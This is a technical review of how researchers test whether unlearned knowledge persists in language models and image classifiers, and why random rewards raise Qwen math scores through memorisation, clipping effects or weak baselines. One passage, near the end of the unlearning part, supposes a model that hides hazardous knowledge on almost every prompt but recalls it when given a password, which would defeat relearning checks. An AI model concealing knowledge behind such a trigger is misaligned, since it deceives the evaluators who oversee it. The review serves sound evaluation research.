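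Readers also have to check which ratio a paper reports. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) defines "recovery rate" as the points one unlearned model regains divided by the points another regains. It raises any score below 25% from a highly unlearned model to 25%, since such a model could otherwise seem to recover knowledge just by starting to guess.

### Pretrained facts came back and some fine-tuned facts did not

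Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference (which subtracts the loss on the forget set) and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. When they made RMU so strong on Years that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, accuracy on V still returned to a high level after retraining. The need to protect other knowledge therefore can't explain why the facts survived.

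On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%. That is at most slightly above the 31.2% that a model never taught the birthdays reached after training on T, so retraining recovered little or nothing for these two methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. If so, an evaluation that teaches a model invented facts and then makes it unlearn them will overestimate how well the method removes knowledge from pretraining. The evidence for this comes from one dataset, and the result was fragile. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After the researchers replaced the duplicates, it no longer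 did. Facts added by fine-tuning can also survive unlearning, as the names of the fictitious writers did in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test detects hidden knowledge when it is certainly there. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping the first half fixed, so the unlearning could not change the layers that had learned them. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the ones the model was supposed to retain. Training on T brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%. This was a fairly hard case because the unlearning had to suppress some people's birthdays and not others', instead of making the model refuse to recall birthdays in general.

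Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suggest that unlearning damages concepts that many facts share. A model can make "Paris" a less likely answer by forgetting that it is the capital of France, or by forgetting what "capital" means. By their measure, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France disrupts the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it disrupts the fact about Paris. If so, training on T would repair the shared concepts and restore the facts in V, even though the facts in T are unrelated to them.

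In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang noted the point at which the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining generally reversed only the unlearning that happened after that point, and they argue that Deeb and Roger found such high recovery because they allowed much more damage. This explanation doesn't weaken the result as evidence of hidden knowledge, since repairing a model's concept of a capital city would not supply the name of any particular capital. It does suggest that unlearning without such damage might last. But when the older methods had to stop at the 0.1% limit, none lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

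### Facts that are not fully independent

The conclusion depends on T not helping with V unless the model already knows the answers. Deeb and Roger could check this directly for the birthdays because they had a model that had never learned them. It scored 31.2%, a little above guessing, but they reported the best result across several learning rates and epochs, which raises scores slightly even when the model has no knowledge to recover. They had no such model for the other three datasets, so they relied on careful selection, and for WMDP they compared the questions automatically and read through the closest remaining pairs.

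Questions about independent facts can also share a shortcut. On WMDP-Bio, a model could learn from the questions in T to choose the longest answer, and score higher on V without knowing any biology. The Years dataset is less prone to this problem because the options are all years of the same length (1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973 in the question about the Spanish king). Recovery was at least 88% there too.

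Stricter selection leaves fewer questions. Sondej and Yang kept only 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. A test on one fifth of the biology set would have 29 questions, and a score near 25% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. The split may not work at all for skills, because practising some programming problems makes a model better at others. For this reason, Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover the unlearning of abilities such as coding.

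### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

A reference model avoids the need for independent facts. It has the same design and training as the original model but never saw the knowledge being tested. Researchers give the unlearned model and the reference model the same later training and compare their gains. Anything the models learn from the new data, including shortcuts in the test, should help both, so only the unlearned model's extra gain is evidence of retained information. The survey *Machine Unlearning* describes an early version, an index that compares an unlearned model's relearn time with that of a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a much lower value suggests that information remains.

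Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, apply the idea to image classifiers that have unlearned a whole class, such as aeroplanes. A classifier of this kind has two parts. The first turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the second, the head, turns the features into a score for each class. The researchers try to restore the forgotten class without using a single picture in training:

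1. They generate random lists of numbers in place of real features and let the head assign each list to a class.
2. For each remaining class, they collect 500,000 such points. They keep the 500 that the head assigns most confidently and the 500 that it assigns least confidently.
3. The confident points keep their labels. The uncertain ones all receive the label of the forgotten class.
4. They train the head on these points and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

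The figures are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The uncertain points do not depict aeroplanes or anything else. They lie near the boundaries between classes, where pictures of the forgotten class may also have ended up.

To score the result, Dehghani and colleagues combine two quantities. R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and R_r is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes. The relearning score is their harmonic mean,

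RS = 2 · R_r · R_f / (R_r + R_f),

which is low if either quantity is low. This prevents a network from earning a high score by calling everything an aeroplane. They then subtract the score of a network retrained from scratch without that class:

ΔRS = RS(unlearned) − RS(retrained).

When aeroplanes were the forgotten class, the retrained network's accuracy on them rose from 0% to 37.9%, while its accuracy on the other classes fell from 95.19% to 92.67%. So R_f = 0.379, R_r = 0.975 and RS = 0.55. A network that had unlearned aeroplanes using the DELETE method had an RS of 0.96, so its ΔRS was 0.41. Without the retrained network for comparison, a reader might have taken the whole 0.96 as evidence of hidden knowledge.

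### Which methods exceed the reference

The table shows averages of the scores that Dehghani and colleagues report for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a ResNet-18 network. The retrained reference averages 0.48.

| Method | How it unlearns a class | Average RS | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | Blocks the class's score and keeps the original network's other predictions | 0.96 | +0.48 |
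| Bad Teacher | Copies an incompetent network on the forgotten pictures | 0.95 | +0.47 |
| SalUn | Trains selected weights on random wrong labels | 0.82 | +0.34 |
| Random Label | Trains on random wrong labels | 0.74 | +0.26 |
| Boundary Shrink | Relabels each picture as the nearest wrong class | 0.73 | +0.25 |
| Learn to Unlearn | Uses altered versions of the forgotten pictures | 0.67 | +0.19 |
| Negative Gradient | Increases the loss on the forgotten pictures | 0.66 | +0.18 |
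| SCRUB | Pushes outputs on the forgotten pictures away from the original's | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Finetune | Trains only on the remaining classes | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Negative Gradient+ | Combines Negative Gradient with training on the remaining classes | 0.37 | −0.11 |

Seven of the ten methods clearly exceed the reference. Averages are a better guide here than the largest difference for any class, which Dehghani and colleagues emphasise. The largest of ten varying differences will often be positive even when their average is close to zero. By that measure, even Finetune exceeds the reference, by 0.18.

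The reference network's average accuracy on a class it had never seen rose from 0% to 32.7%, even though the new training included no pictures of that class. Features learned from nine classes evidently help to separate a tenth. Dates and birthdays are different, because a model cannot work them out from general knowledge. When the researchers used real labelled pictures to train a simple classifier on the retrained network's features, it recognised the missing class 69–86% of the time. A probe of that kind would therefore appear to show hidden knowledge in a network that had none.

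A positive difference does not show what information survived. Most of these unlearning methods train on the forgotten pictures, so they can leave their own trace. Bad Teacher, for example, makes the network unsure about the forgotten class. The network's average confidence was 26% on forgotten pictures that it assigned to other classes, and 96% on pictures from those other classes that it classified correctly. The restoration procedure gives uncertain points the forgotten label, so it may partly be detecting the uncertainty that Bad Teacher created. Either way, the weights still carry information about the forgotten class, but that information may not be the original knowledge.

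A negative difference means that aeroplanes are harder for the unlearned network to relearn than for a network never trained on them to learn. The unlearning has then probably left a trace in the network or caused general damage, so a negative difference does not show especially thorough removal either. Negative Gradient+ lowered average accuracy on the remaining classes to 88.6%, compared with 95.2% for the retrained network.

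The ranking also changes with the data. SCRUB matched the reference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same restoration raised its accuracy on forgotten classes to 75.0%, compared with 46.7% for the reference. *UNO* (2025) found a sharper contrast in image-generating models. After a short relearning attack, every unlearned model trained on celebrity faces produced more of the forgotten class than the retrained reference did, while every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits produced less. Each result came from a single run.

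### When the reference is too costly or not ignorant enough

Retraining is practical for small image networks but quickly becomes impractical as models and datasets grow. *UNO* omits relearning results for ImageNet-1K, a much larger image dataset, because training the reference model from scratch would have taken too much compute. Retraining a large language model would mean repeating its pretraining, so the closest available substitute is usually a model pretrained on filtered data.

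The reference must also lack the knowledge. In one set of experiments by Dehghani and colleagues, a larger type of network retrained without the forgotten class scored 84.6% on that class after the restoration, close to the original network's 88.0%. Networks of this type often start from weights pretrained on a large picture collection. If this one did, its pretraining may have included the class under another name. Whatever the cause, an unlearned network has little room to exceed a reference that recovers nearly all of the original accuracy.

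### Failed recovery does not prove absence

In one of the image experiments, Dehghani and colleagues used DELETE to make a network unlearn five CIFAR-100 classes at once. Their synthetic points left accuracy on those classes at 0%. An older attack that uses five real pictures of each forgotten class raised accuracy to 39.0%, compared with 8.2% for the retrained reference. The network had therefore kept a good deal of information about the classes that the synthetic points did not recover.

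Retraining on T can fail in a similar way. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on the facts in T would recover those facts but leave the others hidden. The result also depends on the training settings. When they tested RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult, they tried many learning rates and training lengths, and the best settings restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model gave. If they had tried only one or two settings, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

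The test relies on fine-tuning to recover whatever information a model still stores, which it has usually been able to do so far. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* considers what would happen if developers learned to block this recovery. A model could then appear to have forgotten hazardous information on almost every prompt but recall it when the prompt contained a password. Someone with full access to the weights but no password could retrain the model on T and still see a score near 25%.

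## Checking what random rewards improved

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so a higher score after such training must come from something the model already had. The gain is recovery if it comes from a general skill, and a test artefact if it comes from memory of the test problems or an ability to answer in the expected form. Splitting the questions into two sets, as researchers do with unlearned facts, can't show which of these explains the gain when the test measures a skill.

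### Gains from random, incorrect and format rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, changing only the rule for giving rewards between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory.

| Reward | Answers that earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
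| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | Any, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that the model puts in a box, as its instructions ask | 13.8 |

The incorrect reward carries more information than its name suggests. The researchers kept only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. They suggest that many of these labels are close to the truth, so the reward still favours mostly sound reasoning. An answer must also be readable to match any label. The random reward is the only one in the table that ignores what the model wrote.

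Random rewards did not reliably help other models, even within the Qwen family. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from them or got worse, and the OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Every reward except the random one clearly raised the scores of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. *Checking the Checkers* describes a related experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on a share of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the rewards reversed, but training did not help with 50% reversed, when the rewards no longer favoured correct answers overall.

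### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Shao and colleagues used a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem. In these experiments, a group had 16 answers.
2. A checking program, or a coin toss, gives each answer a reward r of 0 or 1.
3. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which compares the answer with the rest of its group:

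   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

4. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The method works through the batch in portions before the model writes new answers. Here, each batch of 1,024 answers supplied eight updates of 128 answers each.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and the coin rewards four of them. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each rewarded answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each unrewarded answer has an advantage of −1.

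It is tempting to think that random rewards help a good model because most of the answers they reward are correct. But most of the answers they penalise are correct too. If six of the eight answers are correct, there are 70 ways to choose the four that get a reward:

- In 15 of them, all four rewards go to correct answers. The correct answers then receive four pushes up and two down, a total of +2.
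- In another 15, both wrong answers get a reward. The correct answers receive two pushes up and four down, a total of −2.
- In the other 40, one wrong answer gets a reward, and the correct answers receive three pushes each way.

On average, random rewards give exactly zero push toward correct answers or any other property of the answers, such as their length or whether they contain code. Individual updates still move the weights, so training becomes a random walk. That might improve the model in one run and damage it in the next, so it would not explain a consistent gain.

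Shao and colleagues tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, and the model eventually gained 15–20 points with each. With a probability of zero, it did not change. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a rewarded one, or roughly one problem in each batch of 64. The other groups cause no update because all their answers get the same reward. When a group has a single rewarded answer, that answer has an advantage of about +3.9 and the others have −0.26 each, so the model is occasionally updated strongly towards an arbitrary answer.

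### How clipping may favour what the model already does

The calculation above leaves out clipping, a rule that limits how far the model can move before it writes new answers. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε = 0.2, a token in a rewarded answer gets no further push up once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A token in a penalised answer gets no further push down once its probability has fallen by more than 20%.

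With random rewards, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it still cancel while ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping blocks the increases and leaves only the decreases. Below 0.8, it blocks the decreases and leaves only the increases. On average, clipping therefore pulls the token's probability back towards its earlier value.

Shao and colleagues argue that this pull affects common and rare tokens differently. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, a 20% rise would bring it to 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never pulls it down. Clipping can only pull it up, if its probability falls below 0.68. But clipping pulls down a token that starts at 0.02 as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Over many updates, this could shift probability towards what the model already tends to write.

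When the researchers trained with clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose. Without clipping, it stayed roughly level. They first presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their 2026 revision clipping is the main explanation.

The tests without clipping are less conclusive. Switching clipping off in the software made results vary widely from run to run. Some runs reached high accuracy, but accuracy did not improve meaningfully on average. Making only one update per batch also avoided clipping, and accuracy in those runs was stable but did not improve. However, those runs had only an eighth as many updates, so their accuracy might have stayed flat even with clipping.

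### Reasoning in code

If random rewards strengthen existing habits, the result should depend on whether those habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual habit of solving problems by writing Python programs and predicting their output, even when it can't run them. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, and 60.9% of those answers were correct, compared with only 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

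This correlation could arise because the model uses code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a model's usual approach is risky if that approach works poorly. One version of OLMo2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code.

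The forced opening produced a 15.0-point gain, so more frequent use of code could plausibly account for much of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. Using code is unlikely to be the only useful habit, though. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models and did little for the others. The same test is impossible with purely random rewards, because a reward that depends on whether an answer contains Python is no longer random.

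### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to test problems in the model's pretraining data. Given only the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly and completed the question text for more than half. Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the truncated questions and answered 2.0% correctly.

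The gains from random rewards seem to follow the same pattern. When given 60% of the text of each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the Qwen model could complete the text of 20% of them, and Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points. It could complete none of the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's release, and on those the rewards other than the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems and one problem is worth 3.3 points.

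*Reasoning or Memorization?* provides a larger test with newly generated arithmetic. A program combined whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes into expressions that take five or ten steps to evaluate. The researchers trained on 700 expressions of a given length and tested on 300 others. Many answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

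r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1).

Here a is the model's answer, b is the true answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 would earn about 0.75.

With correct rewards, the Qwen model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and any improvement was marginal, especially on the ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, performance collapsed. These results are good evidence against the idea that a model that is strong at mathematics improves under almost any training.

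The arithmetic test is weaker evidence that memorisation explains everything on MATH-500. Evaluating a long expression without a calculator mostly requires accurate arithmetic. Competition problems also require the model to choose a method, and the arithmetic test might not detect an improvement in that choice. Shao and colleagues also report that the untrained Qwen model still answered familiar problems correctly when they changed the numbers, which would have made a memorised final answer wrong. However, when they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised methods for familiar kinds of problem as well as particular answers, and random rewards could have made both easier to use.

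### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the network for signs that it was retrieving memorised answers. They first measured perplexity in models trained with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the Qwen model's perplexity fell on the answers but rose on the text as a whole, so it became more certain of the answers while getting worse at predicting ordinary wording. In Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both.

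They then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers were responsible for the improvement. Together with other measurements, the results suggested that retrieval of an answer begins in layers 18–20 and that the network adapts to the retrieved signal in layers 21–22.

To test this, the researchers restored the original weights in parts of the trained model and tested it on problems it had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. On the MATH-500 problems, restoring layers 18–20 lowered accuracy from 98% to 86%, while restoring layers 21–22 lowered it by only six points. On the LiveMathBench problems, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored.

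Yan and colleagues call all of these problems "leaked" because of how the model's answers changed, without independent evidence that each one was in the pretraining data. A problem that the model newly solved by writing code, or by boxing its answer properly, would get the same label. The original model also scored 78% on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems in this test, although by definition it should have got them all wrong. The two measurements probably used different prompts or sampling. Even so, the original model could already solve many of these problems, and restoring layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added.

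MinervaMath, another test on which the model improved sharply, gives a further reason to doubt that layers 18–20 only retrieve memorised answers. Yan and colleagues treat the test as contaminated, and restoring these layers lowered accuracy on it from 88% to 72%. Yet *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the Qwen model could complete only 0.37% of the test's problems when given 60% of their text, hardly more than Llama's 0%. The model might have memorised answers without the exact wording of the questions, but these layers could also be doing something more general than retrieving answers.

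A later experiment by Yan and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain depends on retrieval from memory. They trained a simple classifier to detect signs of retrieval in layer 19, and weakened the relevant neurons only when the classifier found them. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right. The intervention made the model fail 19 of those 79, so about 15% of the 128 newly solved problems depended on the weakened neurons. The classifier flagged none of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and none of the 100 LiveMathBench problems. The true share that depends on memory could be higher, because the model may have other routes to the same answers, but the result is far from showing that memory explains the whole gain.

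### Whether the clipping effect is large enough

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with nearly the same settings, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose in runs without clipping and sometimes fell in runs with it.

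The bias from clipping is smaller than the unclipped part of the update, but it can still matter if it is consistent, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards. After T updates, random pushes of size 17 add up to roughly 17√T, while a steady bias of size 1 adds up to T, so the bias would catch up after about 290 updates. This calculation doesn't show that clipping caused the improvement, because it assumes the bias always points the same way, and the actual ratio may be well above 17.

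The training runs provide the stronger objection. Both groups saw some unclipped runs reach high accuracy, but Shao and colleagues found consistent gains only with clipping, a pattern Chen and colleagues did not find. The two groups used different training software and prompts, and either might explain the different results. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model's output more predictable, but they deny that this is enough to improve it, because accuracy sometimes rose as the output became more varied and sometimes failed to rise as it became more predictable.

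Their alternative explanation is that stronger models lose less from wrong rewards. Suppose that n of the G answers in a group are correct. Correct rewards would give those answers a total push, before division by the standard deviation, of

n · (G − n) / G.

Random rewards give them an average push of zero, so this expression is also the average loss. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This fits the observation that training fluctuates more for models with about 50% accuracy than for those with 70%.

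However, the loss is also 1.75 when only two of the 16 answers are correct. Chen and colleagues therefore split the loss by type of reward error. For a model that is usually right, more of it comes from failing to reward correct answers and less from rewarding wrong ones. That may explain why random rewards do less harm to a strong model, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should rise, because the formula still gives correct answers an average push of zero.

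Chen and colleagues' experiments do show that the effect extends beyond Qwen. They trained a Llama model that had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, although it too may have seen the test problems. When they trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while the Llama model and a stronger 32-billion-weight model, QwQ-32B, improved early in training.

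Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain the gains. The Llama result is weak evidence for this, because they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in the original Llama model and its teacher. The weaker Qwen model shows that contamination is not enough to produce a large gain, but it might still be necessary for a gain.

### Starting scores that were too low

A simpler objection is that the model was better at mathematics before training than its starting score suggested. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers' scores were much lower. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one when tested properly. They blame the discrepancies on unsuitable prompts, poor extraction of answers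 from the model's text, and limits on sampling and answer length.

Shao and colleagues' own tests support this complaint. They gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B five different prompts.

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| One from a standardised evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% |
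| One from another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Mock-Latin filler | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The filler has nothing to do with mathematics, yet it added 19.4 points without any training. Random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, only two points above the filler's score, and the standard error of a single score on 500 problems is also about two points. Correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, which none of these prompts matched. The filler's score somewhat overstates how much irrelevant text helps, because it is the best of five and other irrelevant prompts did not always help.

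Format could explain part of the low starting score. With the default prompt, the scoring program couldn't read 21.1% of answers. If it marked all of these wrong, and they were as accurate as the rest, reading them would have raised the score from 49.4% to 49.4 / 78.9 = 62.6%. That gain of 13.2 points is close to the 13.8 points gained from the format reward. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the filler led to a higher score than the standardised prompt, even though fewer of the answers were readable.

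The chat template had a similar effect in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the Qwen model up to the performance it already had without the template.

### Checks for a claimed gain in reasoning

A test of whether training improved reasoning should use problems written after the model's pretraining data was collected. Old benchmarks remain a problem for newer models, since Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B. The new problems should also require the skill being tested, and there should be enough of them to detect a realistic gain. Thirty competition problems are too few, and thousands of arithmetic expressions may miss an improvement in choosing methods. Changing the numbers in old problems also helps, because it distinguishes memorised answers from memorised methods.

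Researchers should also repeat the training on model families with different pretraining data, such as Llama and OLMo, and not just on several sizes of Qwen. A method that strengthens existing behavior can seem very effective on a model whose behavior happens to suit the test. Families differ in many ways at once, so giving random rewards to checkpoints from one model's pretraining, as Mao and colleagues did, allows a closer comparison.

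A fair comparison also requires a good prompt for the untrained model. Researchers can choose this prompt on a separate set of problems, then test both models with the same sampling settings, length limit and answer extraction. If the better prompt raises the untrained model's score to the trained model's level, the training has mainly changed how the model responds to the original prompt.

Shao and colleagues also recommend random rewards as a control for other training methods. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random ones did. That difference estimates the contribution of information about the right answers better than the full gain does, though it may still include ability the model already had.

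## Comparing random and correct rewards on the same model

Mao and colleagues studied a single model, OLMo-2 7B, to avoid the many differences between model families. Its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and these all share one design. The researchers trained the checkpoints with random rewards and, separately, with correct ones. The results with random rewards show how far a checkpoint can improve without feedback about which answers are right, and comparing them with the results from correct rewards shows what that feedback adds.

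They call what they want to measure reachability. It is the highest average score that any allowed training procedure could achieve from a given checkpoint within a fixed budget:

Reach(θ₀) = sup over A of E[J(A(θ₀))].

Here θ₀ is the checkpoint, A is a training procedure, J is the test score, and E averages over the randomness of training. Nobody can try every procedure, but training with random rewards is one of them, so its average gain is a lower bound on how much the checkpoint can improve.

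### Why random rewards cannot reveal the answers

The method rests on a theorem. If each reward is an independent coin toss, then at every step of training

I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

where R is the reward, C is whether the response was correct, X is the problem and H is everything that happened earlier in training. In other words, the reward carries no information about correctness.

When coin tosses determine the rewards, the answer key has no effect on training because no step uses it. Two runs with different keys but the same starting weights, problems, coin tosses and random numbers for sampling would produce identical models. In the first step, both models would write the same responses and receive the same rewards, so they would make the same update. They would then begin the second step with identical weights, and the same would happen in every later step.

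The theorem covers only the rewards. A model can still learn from the wording of the problems and from its own responses, so Mao and colleagues do not claim that the complete ability existed before training. The theorem also takes the training procedure as given. Mao and colleagues chose their procedure partly using 1,224 exploratory runs scored with correct answers. This choice could favour settings that happen to work well, but it could not supply the answers to hundreds of new problems.

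### Three stages in the training of OLMo-2

The main task was arithmetic word problems, such as working out the change from $84 after buying three items at $8 each. A program generated 1,000 problems from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each run made 500 updates with GRPO. The table shows averages over four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones. Mid-training is a stage after the main pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text.

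| Checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | 13.0% |
| Early mid-training (5 billion more) | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 77.5% |
| End of mid-training (50 billion more) | 20.5% | 78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

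Mao and colleagues describe three stages of training. At first, neither reward helps. Later in pretraining, correct rewards become effective while random ones remain weak. In mid-training, random rewards can produce large gains too.

A small gain from random rewards is poor evidence that a model is far from having an ability, as the checkpoint from the end of pretraining shows. Correct rewards only marked responses that this model had written itself, and the test problems used new numbers, so the model must have been close to a usable procedure. Random rewards still rarely led the model to it.

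The starting score is not a reliable guide either. Two checkpoints from earlier in pretraining both scored 3.5%, but correct rewards raised one to an average of 5.3% and the other to 31.1%. With random rewards, both scored 3.0%.

Why mid-training made a difference is less clear. OLMo-2's mid-training data included school mathematics problems similar to those in the test, and training on them may have made the model respond better. Random rewards produced large gains in OLMo-3 only at the end of mid-training, and never produced large gains in SmolLM2, a smaller model.

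### Averages and best runs

The 26.8-point gain is the largest average gain from any of the twelve mid-training checkpoints. The lowest was −11.8 points, only three exceeded 10 points, and the average across all twelve was 3.7 points. The spread of results changed more clearly in mid-training than the average did. Of 96 runs with random rewards, 15 ended with a score of at least 50%, compared with none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints.

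Many of Mao and colleagues' graphs of the stages show the best run at each checkpoint. This can be misleading because the best score tends to rise with the number of runs. At the end of mid-training, the best of the first eight runs scored 23.5%. When the researchers extended the experiment to 32 runs, the best scored 78.0%, but the average stayed at about 14%, below the starting score of 20.5%.

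Picking the best run also uses the answer key. Choosing one of eight runs adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the correct answers, which is very little, but one bit is enough to choose between a model that scores 80% and one that scores 5%. The best run shows that training without correctness feedback can produce a good model, but only the average estimates what a developer should expect from a run chosen without the key.

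Clipping came into play in only about 0.2% of updates, so most of the spread probably comes from the random walk that coin-toss rewards produce. A random walk can still change the average. Mao and colleagues show that for a smooth measure of behaviour f, the expected change from one small update is about

(η²/2) · tr(∇²f · C),

where η is the step size, ∇²f describes how f curves, and C describes how widely the possible updates vary. If f curves upwards, lucky updates help more than unlucky ones hurt. The same can happen with test scores near zero. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain 86.5, so a few very successful runs can outweigh many failures.

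### Training two models on identical responses

Chen and colleagues' explanation for random-reward gains depends on how many of a model's responses are correct. To test whether that alone explains the gains, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on exactly the same responses with the same coin tosses. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and both trained on each set, with 16 runs per combination and no clipping.

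| Model that wrote the responses | Model trained on them | Score before | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training model gained more on average from both sets. The evidence is weaker for the responses written by the pretraining model, because one run that reached 80.0% accounts for most of the average gain. Without that run, the average gain would be 0.4 points. Of the six statistical tests the researchers planned in advance, only one was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. It showed that when both models trained on the pretraining model's responses, the mid-training model's score changed more, whether up or down. The starting model therefore seems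 to matter, but the evidence is firmer for how much a model changes than for whether it improves.

The scoring rule causes a bigger problem. The pretraining model often answered a question and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take the answer from the made-up part. When the researchers ignored everything after the next "Question:", the model's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. The mid-training model's score rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. This suggests that much of the pretraining model's 79.5-point gain from correct rewards came from learning to stop after the answer. If the trained models still averaged 82% under the new rule, the gain would be about 40 points.

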